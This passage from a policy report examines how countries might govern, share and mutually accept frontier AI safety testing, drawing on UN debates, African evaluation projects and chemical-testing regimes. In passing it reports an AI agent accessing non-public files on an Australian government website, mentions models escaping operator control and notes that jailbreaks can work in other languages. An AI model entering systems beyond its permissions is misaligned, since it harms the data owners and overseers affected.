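|---|---|---|
| ITU recommendation, technical procedure | Not alone, but two at the meeting could | No |
| ITU recommendation, policy procedure | Yes, if it attends the meeting | No |
| General Assembly resolution | No, unless the sponsors insist on consensus | No |
| Security Council decision | Yes, if it is a permanent member | Yes |
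| New treaty | No, but it could refuse to join | Only those that join |

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

The leaders of Finland and Norway launched a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models at the UN on 21 September 2026. It deals with testing more directly than the Seoul Statement does. In the text, which appears in President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the signatories want three things:

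- Companies should have safety protocols with "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and give qualified evaluators enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They should also ensure that countries in every region have access to expertise and "trusted evaluation".
- UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring countries together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

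The word "mandatory" is weaker than it looks, because the signatories demand that companies put testing into their own protocols but don't promise to pass laws requiring it. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the Call isn't binding and doesn't create an agency, define the thresholds or set up a global testing system.

The 22 signatories at the launch represented 20 countries and the EU, because two were from Finland and one was the president of the European Commission. Five of the Network's ten members were among them: Australia, Canada, the EU, Kenya and Singapore. The other five (France, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States) were not, and neither was China. Eight of the countries represented have no seat in the Network, even through the EU: Bahrain, Iceland, Kazakhstan, Moldova, Norway, South Africa,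 Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

These eight signatories are some of the best evidence that governments outside the Network want independent testing, but their signatures are weaker evidence of whether they would accept the Network's version of it.

The proposed institution would depend heavily on an agreed test. Scholefield and colleagues found that treaty proposals set training compute thresholds anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. Once governments choose a number, though, anyone with the developer's records can check whether a model exceeds it. But governments can't tell whether a model has crossed a capability threshold until they agree on how to measure the capability. If the United States and China ran different cyberattack tests, they could disagree about whether they had a reason to meet.

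The Call's organisers avoided some arguments by leaving the institution's form open. According to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026), Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, would personally like a UN body similar to the IAEA, but he didn't want other people's reservations about the UN to delay the Call. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, sees the G7 and G20 as more focused places for discussion. The G20 is an interesting compromise because its members include the United States, China, India and Brazil. Britain will chair the G20 in 2027 and plans to put AI at the centre of the group's work.

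### Should everyone affected help to write the tests?

The main argument for using the UN is legitimacy, since a country that has to follow a rule should have some say in writing it. Guterres made a broader version of this argument in India in February 2026, saying that AI's future "cannot be decided by a handful of countries" (The Telegraph India, *We reject global AI governance*). Sam Altman of OpenAI told the Security Council in September that the most important decisions needed democratic processes and could not be left to "labs in San Francisco alone" (The Indian Express, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*).

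Countries that build no frontier models can still be harmed by them. On the day Altman spoke, Australia's prime minister said that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website in June and accessed non-public files. Australia at least belongs to the Network, but the same thing could happen to a country that had no say in how to test such agents.

The legitimacy argument is fairly weak while the methods are voluntary. A ministry in Peru can ignore the Network's guide without penalty. The argument becomes much stronger if trade law, lenders or large buyers start to treat the guide as the normal way to test, because Peru would then be following rules it had no chance to change.

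How much the ITU and other UN bodies could add also depends on the part of the test. Countries can't improve the formula for a margin of error by voting on it, but how much risk a hospital should accept is a political question, and Peru's government has as much right to an opinion on it as Britain's. Many decisions are both technical and political. Choosing a test's languages, for example, requires technical knowledge but also determines whose safety the test measures. The Network has no Latin American member, so its testers could easily overlook Quechua.

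Negotiating tests through a UN body would give more governments an equal vote, but it wouldn't necessarily produce better tests or give the people affected a say. Some governments might use the negotiations to promote tests that serve their own purposes, such as checking whether a model criticises the ruling party and calling the result a safety score.

### Objections from governments outside the Network

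China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, complained to the Security Council about countries forming a "petty us-versus-them clique in the tech sector". He said such groups raised the risk of fragmented technical standards and incompatible systems, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. President Lula of Brazil accused a handful of technology companies of bypassing the UN and its scientific panel, as Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports.

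Russia's deputy ambassador said that international dialogue should be inclusive, consensus-based and between governments. But he also said that each country should decide for itself how humans keep control of AI, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a report for China's state news agency. His position would give Russia a say in other countries' methods without committing it to use them.

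None of these reported remarks was about the Network's guide, and no government appears to have objected to it publicly. But the remarks suggest how a government might object if the Network presented the guide as a finished global norm. China would have a practical reason to object too, since its developers would have to pass tests that their American competitors' government had helped to write.

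### Expertise, secrecy and speed

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council, "You cannot govern technology you do not understand." He has a point about testing, because qualified evaluators are scarce and the ITU's delegates mostly know about communications. A negotiation among 194 governments could easily produce a test that all of them accepted but that measured very little.

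However, UN bodies can hire or borrow experts. The IAEA employs nuclear inspectors, and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent AI researchers, co-chairs the scientific panel. A lack of expertise is a good reason for the UN not to write the first draft, but a weaker reason to deny other countries a chance to comment on it.

Secrecy is a harder obstacle, because an ITU study group, like SC 42, could work only on the public part of a method. A specialised institution with its own inspectors and secure laboratories could handle more of the method, but governments would have to trust it with material that the British and American institutes don't always share with their allies.

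Concerns about speed apply mostly to treaties. AlgorithmWatch, a German civil rights group, criticised the September Call, arguing that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, wants the EU and the United States to enforce the laws they already have, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. The ITU can be much quicker. It can approve an uncontroversial recommendation within months of a finished draft, though its short deadlines wouldn't help with a controversial one.

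Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested starting with agreements narrow enough for every country to support. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that his example was a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also proposed evaluation systems that would let states assess frontier models, and Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) adds that he wanted common standards for testing them. A ban would be easier to agree on than a test because nearly every country has already renounced biological weapons. But governments would still need a test to find out which models could help someone break the ban.

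### What the United States rejects

The American government has opposed global governance of AI throughout 2026. Kratsios said in February that the United States "totally" rejected it. In June, Jacob Helberg of the State Department urged countries to seek "innovation sovereignty" through partnerships among free-market economies, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). President Trump told the General Assembly in September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

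Kratsios went into more detail at the Security Council the next day, saying that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) quotes this line from the American mission's text. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* quotes him as saying that "a global regulator" would not secure a prosperous future, and that other countries should make laws for their own people.

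This is a large change from 2024. Near the end of that year, at a Security Council meeting chaired by the United States, a British diplomat thanked the Americans for their leadership on AI governance and for the first General Assembly resolution on AI (Kariuki, *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*). The American resolution on testing remains in place, but the US government's views have changed.

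The United States still supports some international work on testing. Kratsios told the Security Council that it and similar bodies should share best practices so that countries can build their own expertise. He also mentioned American work with leading developers on testing new models. The United States also remains active in the ITU. Bogdan-Martin, the American who leads it, won re-election in November with 164 of 173 votes.

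American officials could therefore object to a UN body that decides which models are safe to release, but accept one that distributes a voluntary testing guide. But many supporters of working through the UN want more than a guide. The September signatories want governments to consider an institution that can verify compliance, and France's foreign minister told the Security Council that countries should write rules together within the UN.

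A General Assembly resolution could avoid most of this dispute if it invited countries to use an existing ISO/IEC standard and left decisions about acceptable risk to each government. The United States could not veto the resolution, but its developers and government would still control access to many of the models that other countries most want to test.

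## What states without an institute can do themselves

A standard or a UN resolution would give a country without an institute a text to follow, but a government can adopt a text and never test a model. Five questions help to show whether the adoption means much:

1. Can the state choose what to test?
2. Can it run the test?
3. Can it repeat the test after an update?
4. Can it publish the result?
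5. Can it act on the result?

A state may pass some of these tests and fail others. A ministry that runs a British benchmark on a developer's free credits, for example, hasn't chosen the questions, and its credits may run out before the next version of the model is released. The third question is easy to overlook, but developers update chatbots often, so a result from March may describe a product that is no longer available in September.

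### Control over the design and the computers

The best evidence on the first four questions comes from the November 2026 study by Adan and colleagues, who examined twelve African evaluation projects and the Network's three joint exercises. The four parts of their PAAI framework are power, access, adequacy and independence.

Power means control over the test's design and the infrastructure it runs on, such as computers, model access, data and money. Access means the terms on which other people provide that infrastructure, including how long they provide it. Adequacy depends on whether the test is rigorous and suits the place where people will use the system. Independence is the ability to choose targets, run tests, publish results and continue testing without anyone's permission.

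The two kinds of power give four possible arrangements:

| | Evaluator controls at least part of the infrastructure | Others control the infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| **Evaluator designs the test** | Constrained independence (money still limits it) | Dependent innovation |
| **Others design the test** | Execution without design | Extractive collaboration |

Some of these labels are harsher than the cases they describe. Adan and colleagues use "extractive collaboration" even for work in which Kenyan staff wrote some of the test tasks and received credit as co-authors. They chose that label because other institutes decided what counted as harm and how to score it.

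PAAI covers the first four questions quite well, but it doesn't ask what happens after a bad result.

### Twelve African projects

Adan and colleagues searched for projects carried out between November 2022 and December 2025. They found more than 200 candidate sources, assessed 47 in detail and kept 12 projects. These are the projects with good public documentation, so they may not represent AI evaluation in Africa as a whole.

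| Project | Subject | Source of computing or model access | Independence of African evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's multilingual exercise | Safety in Kiswahili | Singapore's institute | None |
| Network's agent exercise | Fraud and data leaks in Kiswahili | Singapore's institute | Minimal |
| Uhura | Science questions and truthfulness in six languages | OpenAI credits | Partial |
| AfroBench | 15 kinds of task in 64 languages | Google and OpenAI credits | Partial |
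| IrokoBench | Three tasks in 17 languages | Five short-term sources | Partial |
| Lelapa AI | Its own small language model | Microsoft credits | Partial |
| Sunbird AI | Speech recognition in two languages | Hewlett Foundation grant | High |
| SAfriSenti | Sentiment in tweets in five languages | University computers and paid cloud services | High |
| Barcelona ultrasound study | Scans from five African countries | Spanish team | Not assessed |
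| Georgia Tech medical study | Cultural bias about herbal remedies | American team | Not assessed |
| Qhala | Critique of OpenAI's HealthBench | None used | Of the critique only |
| Rwandan review | Studies of AI in universities | None used | Of the analysis only |

Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the link between controlling infrastructure and being independent is somewhat circular, because they count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. Their treatment of money also affects the result. They count a grant as the evaluator's own resource, since the funder can't normally take it back halfway through, but a company's credits as only partly the evaluator's. Sunbird would still need new funding when its grant ended.

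A shortage of powerful computers is a smaller obstacle than one might expect. Sunbird's study used about 20 hours of processor time, and the Barcelona study ran on a single consumer graphics card. Ten of the Barcelona study's co-authors, from African institutions, were credited with collecting images, but the Spanish team did the design and analysis. To do this work themselves, the African hospitals would have needed expertise and a mandate as well as the card.

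The two most independent projects tested speech recognition and sentiment analysis of tweets, which have little to do with cyberattacks or biological weapons. There is no record that any of the benchmarking projects had access to a model before its release, or to the inner workings of a commercial model. A state that copied Sunbird's arrangement could therefore still learn little about frontier risks.

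### Who ran the models in the joint exercises

To see whether poverty alone explained the African pattern, Adan and colleagues recorded what each Network member did in each joint exercise. All ten members took part in the three exercises except the United States, which took no part in the third, so there are 29 records.

| Documented role | Records |
|---|---|
| Led all or part of an exercise and ran models | 8 |
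| Ran models without leading | 5 |
| Contributed without running models | 9 |
| No role recorded | 7 |

All seven blank records come from the 2024 pilot, whose report names only the three institutes that led it.

Kenya's part in the design grew from one exercise to the next. In the multilingual exercise, its staff marked the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis for that language. In the agent exercise, they also built ten new tasks, with tools, on fraud, phishing and impersonation. France was the only other member outside the leadership to contribute new tasks. But Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform, and the scoring followed Singapore's rules. Australia, France and South Korea also contributed substantially to the design without leading, and all three ran models, while there is no record of Kenya running one in any exercise.

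Canada, a rich country, has no record of running models either. Its staff translated and marked answers in Cantonese and Farsi, analysed the results and helped study the hacking logs. Japan helped lead the multilingual exercise and ran its own tests, but has no record of running models in the agent exercise. National income alone therefore can't explain which countries ran the models.

The documents cannot show whether members chose these roles. Canada may have preferred to contribute languages, since Singapore already had a working platform and results are easier to compare if one team runs everything. Kenya may have made the same choice, or wanted to run its tasks but lacked the means. The reports may also have left out some work. Adan and colleagues plan to interview participants, which is probably the only way to find out.

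To make a future exercise more useful to a member like Kenya, they propose that each participant lead the work on at least one type of harm, get its own access to the models, and have the right to publish separately and keep using the data and tools. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a mandate lasting several years, but no documented computing power of its own. Kenya is a member of the Network, but it still can't clearly answer yes to the second or third question.

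### A health ministry compares two chatbots

A state without an institute can do better on all five questions if it picks an easier subject. For example, a health ministry might want a chatbot to answer patients' questions in a national language and have offers from two suppliers. NAAIMES (2026) doesn't explain how to write a new test, so Singapore AISI's advice on testing whole systems is more useful here.

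Nurses write 200 questions, 20 on each of ten topics such as malaria, pregnancy and children's medicines. They phrase them as patients would, so some are vague or misspelled, and a few are requests the chatbot should refuse. The ministry tests the finished products with their filters on, putting each question to both chatbots three times, in a new conversation each time. This gives 200 × 3 × 2 = 1,200 answers.

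A language model grades all 1,200 answers against written criteria. People then check 240 of them, one from each chatbot for each of 120 randomly chosen questions. Checking all three of each chatbot's answers to 40 questions would take as long but give less information, because a chatbot's answers to the same question tend to be similar. The reviewers don't know which chatbot wrote an answer or how the model graded it. At five minutes each, the checks take 20 hours.

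The results might look like this:

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's pass rate on 600 answers | 78% | 74% |
| Wrongly passed, out of 120 checked | 18 | 6 |
| Wrongly failed, out of 120 checked | 3 | 3 |
| Correction | −12.5 points | −2.5 points |
| Corrected pass rate | 65.5% | 71.5% |

The judge put A ahead by four points, but the human checks put B ahead by six. Perhaps A writes long, confident answers that the judge scores too highly. If the ministry had checked only A's answers and applied the same correction to both chatbots, A would still have looked better. The ministry therefore has to check each product separately, particularly in a language that judges handle badly.

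The margin of error for the six-point gap is roughly 11 points, assuming the two scores are independent, so the ministry can't conclude that B is better overall. It could choose on price, or look at the topics where the chatbots differ most, though 20 questions per topic can reveal only large differences.

Averages can also hide dangerous mistakes. Even if the reviewers find no dangerous answers among the 120 they check from B, the true rate could be as high as about 2.5%, or 250 dangerous answers if patients asked 10,000 questions a day. For medicine doses, where a single mistake could kill a child, the ministry might have the chatbot refer every question to a nurse. Repeated attempts can also reveal when a chatbot gives the correct dose twice and a wrong one the third time, which an average would obscure.

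This evidence is enough to choose a product for a small trial, switch off weak topics and tell the supplier what to fix. Having nurses answer some of the same questions would make it more useful, because a 70% pass rate could be better or much worse than what the existing telephone line achieves.

The ministry can also reuse the questions after an update. Suppose it counts a question as passed if at least two of the three answers pass, and after the update B fails 24 questions it used to pass and passes 10 it used to fail. B's score has fallen by seven percentage points, with a margin of error of about six, so the update probably did some harm. Before the ministry relies on this result, people should check a fresh sample, because the judge may make different mistakes with the new version. The ministry should also keep the questions secret from the supplier.

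This test doesn't cover the main frontier risks. The model inside the chatbot might be able to break into the hospital's network, help somebody make a virus more dangerous or escape its operator's control, and questions about malaria wouldn't reveal it. If the chatbot refuses to discuss viruses, that is evidence only about this product, because a criminal could use the same model through another one. The test also doesn't show whether patients follow the advice or get better.

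### France's advice on limited resources

Even a modest test takes nurses away from patients, so a ministry has to decide which tests are worth running. France's institute, INESIA, wrote the Network's paper on this problem. According to UK AISI's summary, the paper recommends lightweight tests, but evaluators should first work out what decision the results will inform, who will make it and which results would change the next step. They should also state the limits of the work in their reports.

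The first step can make a lot of testing unnecessary. If the ministry has already signed a contract for A that it can't cancel, comparing A with B is a waste of time. It would learn more by testing which of A's topics to switch off. IDinsight's *How AI evaluation works in practice* similarly describes how people who run AI projects try to learn enough to decide whether to continue, adapt or pause.

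A short first test works well for finding common failures. If a chatbot answers half of 20 questions in the wrong language, the ministry doesn't need to ask the other 180. But 20 questions can miss a rare failure. If 5% of answers are dangerous, there is a 36% chance that a set of 20 contains none. A ministry should therefore stop early if the results are bad, but test much more before accepting good ones.

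The same problem is worse for dangerous capabilities, because a small team may have little experience of elicitation (getting a model to show what it can do). A small state usually has to decide whether to update its software sooner, and it could base that decision on other testers' published results, which is cheaper than running its own tests. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that 21,730 agent runs for one public leaderboard cost about $40,000. It also describes a comparison in which the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold between agent set-ups, so a state running such tests may save more by choosing a cheaper set-up than by cutting questions.

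States may also be able to use institutions they already have, as France does. According to LeMagIT's *Évaluation des risques de l’IA*, the French institute, INESIA, brings together four existing public bodies, including the national cybersecurity agency and the computer science institute Inria. INESIA's plan for 2026–27 includes supplying test tools to at least 16 national regulators. A smaller state may already have a cybersecurity team, a medicines regulator and a university that works on its languages, and a few people from each could run the chatbot test without a new agency.

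### Which tools and programmes people have used

Companies and donors announce many programmes, so documented use is better evidence than an offer of help.

| Support | Documented use | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI credits | Uhura, AfroBench and IrokoBench | Researchers must apply again for each project |
| Microsoft credits | Lelapa AI trained and tested a model on eight high-end processors | Access ends with the credit agreement |
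| Hewlett Foundation grant | Sunbird's speech recognition study | More work needs a new grant |
| GIZ, Germany's development agency | Thirteen assessments in sub-Saharan Africa and Asia Pacific | Lighter than a full audit |
| Inter-American Development Bank | A published audit of a Brazilian hospital system | One system |

The company programmes help least with the third and fourth questions. Adan and colleagues found none that offers long-term access with automatic renewal, and none of the commercial ones discloses its rules on what researchers may publish. IrokoBench drew on support from five sources, each with its own application. Credits are enough for a single study, but a health ministry that needs to retest a chatbot for years should probably pay for its own access. Access for 1,200 short answers would cost less than $100 at the illustrative price used earlier.

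Open tools have also been useful. AfroBench has a smaller version that others can run more cheaply, and GIZ has published its assessment method. But free software doesn't guarantee that a state will run its own tests. Singapore's staff ran Kenya's tasks on Moonshot, even though anyone can download it.

There is some evidence that people learn by doing this work. Kenya made its progress between the joint exercises in only about five months. In Chile, the GobLab at Adolfo Ibáñez University has worked on bias and transparency assessments of more than a dozen public-sector models since 2021, according to Galdon Clavell and Magaard. A university lab like this could give a state much of what it needs from an institute, at least for systems its own government uses.

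The UN Development Programme commissioned a study of Latin America's AI market and the effects of biased systems there. The study could help governments choose what to test, but it does not train people to run the tests. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh want more countries to have tools, standard methods and public case studies that they can keep using. Continued use is the hardest part to achieve, because all twelve African projects depended on temporary resources.

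Galdon Clavell and Magaard think the underlying problem is a lack of money and demand more than a lack of skill. They want development banks and foundations to require an independent evaluation whenever they pay for an important AI system. Their organisation, Eticas, carries out such audits and would benefit from the rule, but the idea is still sensible because a funder can insist on an audit in a country with no AI law. Governments could also spend more on oversight themselves. Brazil's national AI plan is worth about $4.25 billion through 2028, and less than 0.5% of that (at most about $21 million) is for oversight and governance.

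### Are frontier tests the wrong tests for poorer countries?

Galdon Clavell and Magaard also argue that the institutes test for the wrong things. Researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin American public services alone, but the pair counted fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments in a decade across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean and South and Southeast Asia. Eticas audited one national system that gave 3.9 million children a risk score for child welfare. It found that the system mostly detected poverty, a flaw that testing whether a language model can write malware would not have uncovered.

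They go further and claim that the institutes have no tools for systems already in use. This is a bit unfair to Singapore, whose method is about such systems, but it describes the Network's agreed guide better.

The usual reply is that frontier models are used everywhere and their risks cross borders. Someone in another country can use a model to defraud people in Nairobi, whether or not Kenya has approved it. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh list crime and other misuse, false information and failures in critical systems among the most pressing current concerns, and say all three have already caused real harm. The tasks Kenya's institute chose to write for AI agents also support this reply, since they cover fraud, phishing and impersonation, which are local problems as well as risks from frontier models.

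The reply shows that poorer countries need the results of frontier tests, but it doesn't show that they should all run the tests themselves. If British testers find that a model gives useful advice about nerve agents, the finding matters just as much in Malawi, because it is the same model. But nobody in Britain is likely to check whether an AI system used for welfare in Malawi misclassifies poverty as neglect. A state with three evaluators would usually learn more by testing systems that no other state has a reason to test.

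Some frontier tests also depend on local knowledge, since foreign testers may not speak the language in which a jailbreak works. A small state could add 50 harmful requests to the health ministry's 200 questions and learn something the developer doesn't know.

### What a state can do with a bad result

A state that hosts no AI developer can't order one to stop training a model. It has most power as a customer, and most of all before it signs a contract. The health ministry could require its supplier to:

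- give notice of updates and let the ministry test them first
- allow the ministry to publish its results
- fix dangerous failures by a fixed date
- accept suspension or cancellation if it doesn't

Without these terms, the ministry could find that a chatbot has become worse and still have to pay for it.

A government can also use its existing regulators. A medicines agency could forbid hospitals from using a chatbot to work out drug doses, and a central bank could stop banks from letting an AI agent make payments. These rules would apply to private companies as well as ministries, and the regulator wouldn't need the developer's cooperation.

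Removing a product from the whole market is harder, but Italy temporarily got ChatGPT withdrawn in 2023. At the end of March, its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline there and restored it about a month later, after adding privacy information and an age check. The dispute was about data protection, not a failed safety test, and Italy could rely on EU law. A developer might find it cheaper to leave a much smaller market than to change its product, and people there could still reach the chatbot through a foreign connection. A ban would be even less effective against a model with downloadable weights, because nobody can recall the copies.

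Good tests may give a state some influence over developers without a ban. Alliancy's *L'Inria doit faire de la recherche de très haut niveau dans l'urgence* quotes Bruno Sportisse, the head of Inria, as saying that developers are interested in talking to the institute when it has its own test benches. A small state might attract the same interest with a high-quality test in a language that the developer can't assess well. But Sportisse also says that evaluation will remain utopian if developers refuse to share information such as model weights. States with less money and fewer researchers than France have even more reason to worry about this.

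Publication can put pressure on governments too. In 2022, experts examined a facial recognition system in Buenos Aires on a court's orders. They found that officials had used it to search for more than 15,000 people who weren't on the fugitive list, the only people the law allowed it to search for, and a court declared the system unconstitutional. By contrast, the audit of the child-welfare system was finished in March 2020 but has never been published. The state chose what to test and received the results, but the families whose children the system scored couldn't use them.

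## Pooling testing and accepting results from other countries

A state that can't afford its own tests for dangerous abilities could share an institute with its neighbours, or accept results from a country that already has testers. The EU's AI Office is roughly such a shared institute, and the AI Act gives it legal powers. The regional bodies planned for Africa and Southeast Asia would have no comparable powers, and neither has an announced budget.

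### The proposal for an African institute

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams et al., 2025) proposes one AI safety institute for the whole continent. It would test models developed in Africa, study the risks in the region and help governments reduce them. It would also try to secure enough computing power to evaluate frontier models, which African groups currently find difficult. The paper cites an estimate that Africa has less than 1% of the world's supercomputers.

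That figure probably overstates the problem. An institute that tests a commercial model through the developer's interface doesn't need a supercomputer. Countries could also share the cost of staff, which is larger than the cost of computing. If the 55 members of the African Union split the $10 million budget of an average institute equally, each would pay about $180,000 a year, not much more than one engineer costs in a rich country.

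A shared institute could also build teams of markers in many languages. Segun and colleagues want benchmarks in at least 25 African languages. Africans speak roughly 2,000 languages, so the members would have to agree on whose languages to cover first.

The proposal for the institute doesn't specify a host, a budget or a starting date. Demand from governments may also be weak. Of the 41 African countries in a survey that ended in November 2023, only 11 showed any activity, by government or anyone else, on the safety, accuracy and reliability of AI. Kenya is the obvious country to build on because it belongs to the Network.

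Segun and colleagues also want an annual African Union forum on AI safety, which would negotiate with technology companies on behalf of the whole continent. The forum might prove more valuable than the institute's computers, because a developer can easily ignore a request for access from one small country but would find it harder to ignore a joint request from 55 countries.

### ASEAN's network and its missed dates

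Southeast Asia is further along. The leaders of ASEAN, the region's association of states, adopted a declaration on an AI safety network on 26 October 2025, which ASEAN (2025) published as ASEAN AI SAFE. According to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*, the network is voluntary and non-binding. It is meant to share knowledge, coordinate research and support national and regional safeguards. The leaders left ministers to work out its funding model.

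The digital ministers endorsed the declaration in January 2026. The planned secretariat would be based in Kuala Lumpur (Bernama, *ASEAN AI Safety Network Secretariat To Be Based In Kuala Lumpur*, 2026), and a council of senior officials would provide strategic direction (US-ASEAN Business Council, *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026*, 2025).

None of this is a testing programme. The ASEAN ministers' *2026 Hanoi Digital Declaration* (2026) links the network to sharing advice on AI infrastructure, exploring practical uses and setting up sandboxes, but doesn't mention evaluating models.

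The start date has also slipped. In *Remarks for Opening Ceremony of ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit 2025*, ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao Kim Hourn, looked forward to the network's formal establishment by early 2026 (Kao, 2025). In July 2026, he promised it "within this year" in *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance* (Kao, 2026). ASEAN doesn't appear to have announced the formal establishment, a budget or any tests by late November.

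ISIS Malaysia's *As AI use implodes, concerns arise over states’ ability to mitigate risks* (2025) argued that Malaysia's new AI office had to build its own expertise before it could credibly lead the region.

Singapore is the only ASEAN country in the Network, and it already has a testing platform and people who have led joint exercises. It has also shown that it will pay for regional security work. Lianhe Zaobao's *我国未来五年再拨3000万元 加强亚细安网络安全韧性* reports that in October 2026 Singapore promised S$30 million over five years to a regional cybersecurity centre, which has trained more than 2,200 people. The new money will cover AI-related cyber risks, but it pays for training, not model tests. Baharudin's *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows* (2026) reports that Singapore's announced plans for chairing ASEAN are to get more firms to use AI and to make it easier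 to move data across borders.

Most states will therefore have to rely on foreign test results for some time. Governments already do this in other fields, and chemistry has the most developed arrangements.

### How countries accept one another's chemical safety data

Chemical companies once had the problem that CSIS predicts for AI developers, which is that each country could demand its own tests. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, dealt with much of this in 1981, when its Council decided that every member must accept safety data from another member's laboratory if the laboratory followed two sets of rules.

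The OECD's Test Guidelines describe how to run experiments, such as exposing fish to a substance for 96 hours and counting the deaths. Its Principles of Good Laboratory Practice cover how the laboratory works. One named person is responsible for each study, staff write the plan before they start, a separate quality team checks the work, and the laboratory archives its raw data so that an inspector can reconstruct the study.

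Suppose an Indian laboratory tests a new industrial chemical that a company wants to sell in Japan:

1. The laboratory records the batch and its purity, then runs the test according to the guideline.
2. India's monitoring authority inspects the laboratory regularly and can audit individual studies.
3. The company submits the study to the Japanese regulator, which can't demand a repeat merely because the work took place in India.
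4. The regulator decides whether the chemical is safe enough for Japan.

Japan has to accept the data but can decide for itself whether the risk is acceptable. This is probably the most useful feature for AI, since governments disagree much more about how much risk to tolerate than about how to count the fish that die in a test.

Japan can trust Indian inspectors without checking them itself because teams from other countries visit each monitoring authority in the OECD system about once every ten years, watch it at work and report what they find.

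India isn't a member of the OECD, but non-members have been able to join this system in two steps since 1997. A country first joins provisionally, accepting other countries' data while it builds its own inspection programme. If the programme passes a review, the others must accept that country's data too. Argentina, Brazil, Malaysia, Singapore and South Africa have also completed the process. The OECD estimated in 2019 that the system saves governments and companies about €309 million a year.

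### Laboratories for the chemical weapons treaty

The Chemical Weapons Convention needs a stricter system because its members include bitter rivals, and a laboratory's finding could support an accusation of a war crime. If inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) take samples away for analysis, at least two OPCW-designated laboratories must examine them. The OPCW codes the samples and adds controls, some clean and some containing a known chemical, so that the laboratories can't tell which sample is real.

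Any of the treaty's 193 member states can nominate a laboratory. The laboratory needs a recognised quality system, normally with accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, and must do well in the OPCW's proficiency tests. In these tests, the organisers add chemicals to material such as soil or water. The laboratory has 15 days to identify them and submit the evidence, and it fails if it reports a chemical that isn't there.

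To earn designation, a laboratory needs good results on three tests in a row, with the top grade on at least two. It then has to keep taking the tests, and a bad result can lead to suspension. Laboratories in China, India, Iran, Russia and the United States have all met the standard.

A dispute in 2018 shows the limits of this system. After the poisoning of Sergei Skripal in the English city of Salisbury, designated laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the nerve agent. Russia's foreign minister then pointed out that a Swiss laboratory had also found traces of a chemical connected with a different agent, BZ. The OPCW explained that it had added this chemical to a control sample to check the laboratory's work. Russia still rejected the British account. The analysis identified the nerve agent but could not show who had used it, and better laboratory work would not have made Russia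 accept blame.

### Accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025

ISO/IEC 17025 is the general standard for the competence of testing laboratories, whether they measure lead in water or check crash helmets. A laboratory applies to an accreditation body, usually the national one. Assessors examine its methods, staff records and estimates of uncertainty, and watch staff carry out tests. The laboratory must also compare its results with those of other laboratories where it can, often through proficiency tests.

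Accreditation covers only the tests on a published list. A laboratory accredited to measure lead may be bad at measuring arsenic. Similarly, accrediting an AI institute to run multiple-choice benchmarks would not imply that it could contain a hacking agent.

The accreditation bodies also evaluate one another. Under an arrangement dating from 2000, bodies covering more than 100 economies treat one another's accreditations as equivalent to their own. A government can still refuse a foreign report unless its law or a treaty requires it to accept the report.

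| | OECD chemical data | Chemical weapons laboratories | ISO/IEC 17025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What others accept | The data from a study | The chemicals identified in a sample | The laboratory's competence at listed tests |
| How competence is checked | National inspections, with foreign reviews of the inspectors | Accreditation and repeated proficiency tests | Assessors' visits and comparisons with other laboratories |
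| Who may join | OECD members, and other countries after a review | Laboratories nominated by a treaty member | Any laboratory |
| Must governments accept the result? | They must accept the data | No, they can dispute it | Only if a law or treaty requires it |

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A chemical stays the same after the test, so if the Japanese regulator wants to check the Indian study, it can buy the substance, repeat the test and find that roughly the same number of fish die. But a developer can change a chatbot overnight without changing its name. If the report recorded the exact version, as a chemical laboratory records the batch, a ministry could see that the report was out of date, but it still wouldn't know what the new version does.

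Institutes also have no known standard of hacking ability against which to check their measurements, whereas the organisers of an OPCW test know what is in the soil because they put it there. If UK AISI scores a model at 60% on a cyberattack test and Japan's institute scores it at 40%, both may have worked competently, and a third institute with better prompts might get 75%. OECD guidelines are meant to leave little room for a laboratory's ingenuity, but a test of a dangerous capability depends on the tester's ingenuity. Countries could therefore accept one another's results more easily on tests with fixed prompts than on attempts to find a model's best performance.

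Language also makes it harder for one country to rely on another's AI tests, because a model that refuses a request in English may comply with it in Telugu. Chemical tests don't have this problem, since a substance that poisons fish in India will poison the same species in Japan.

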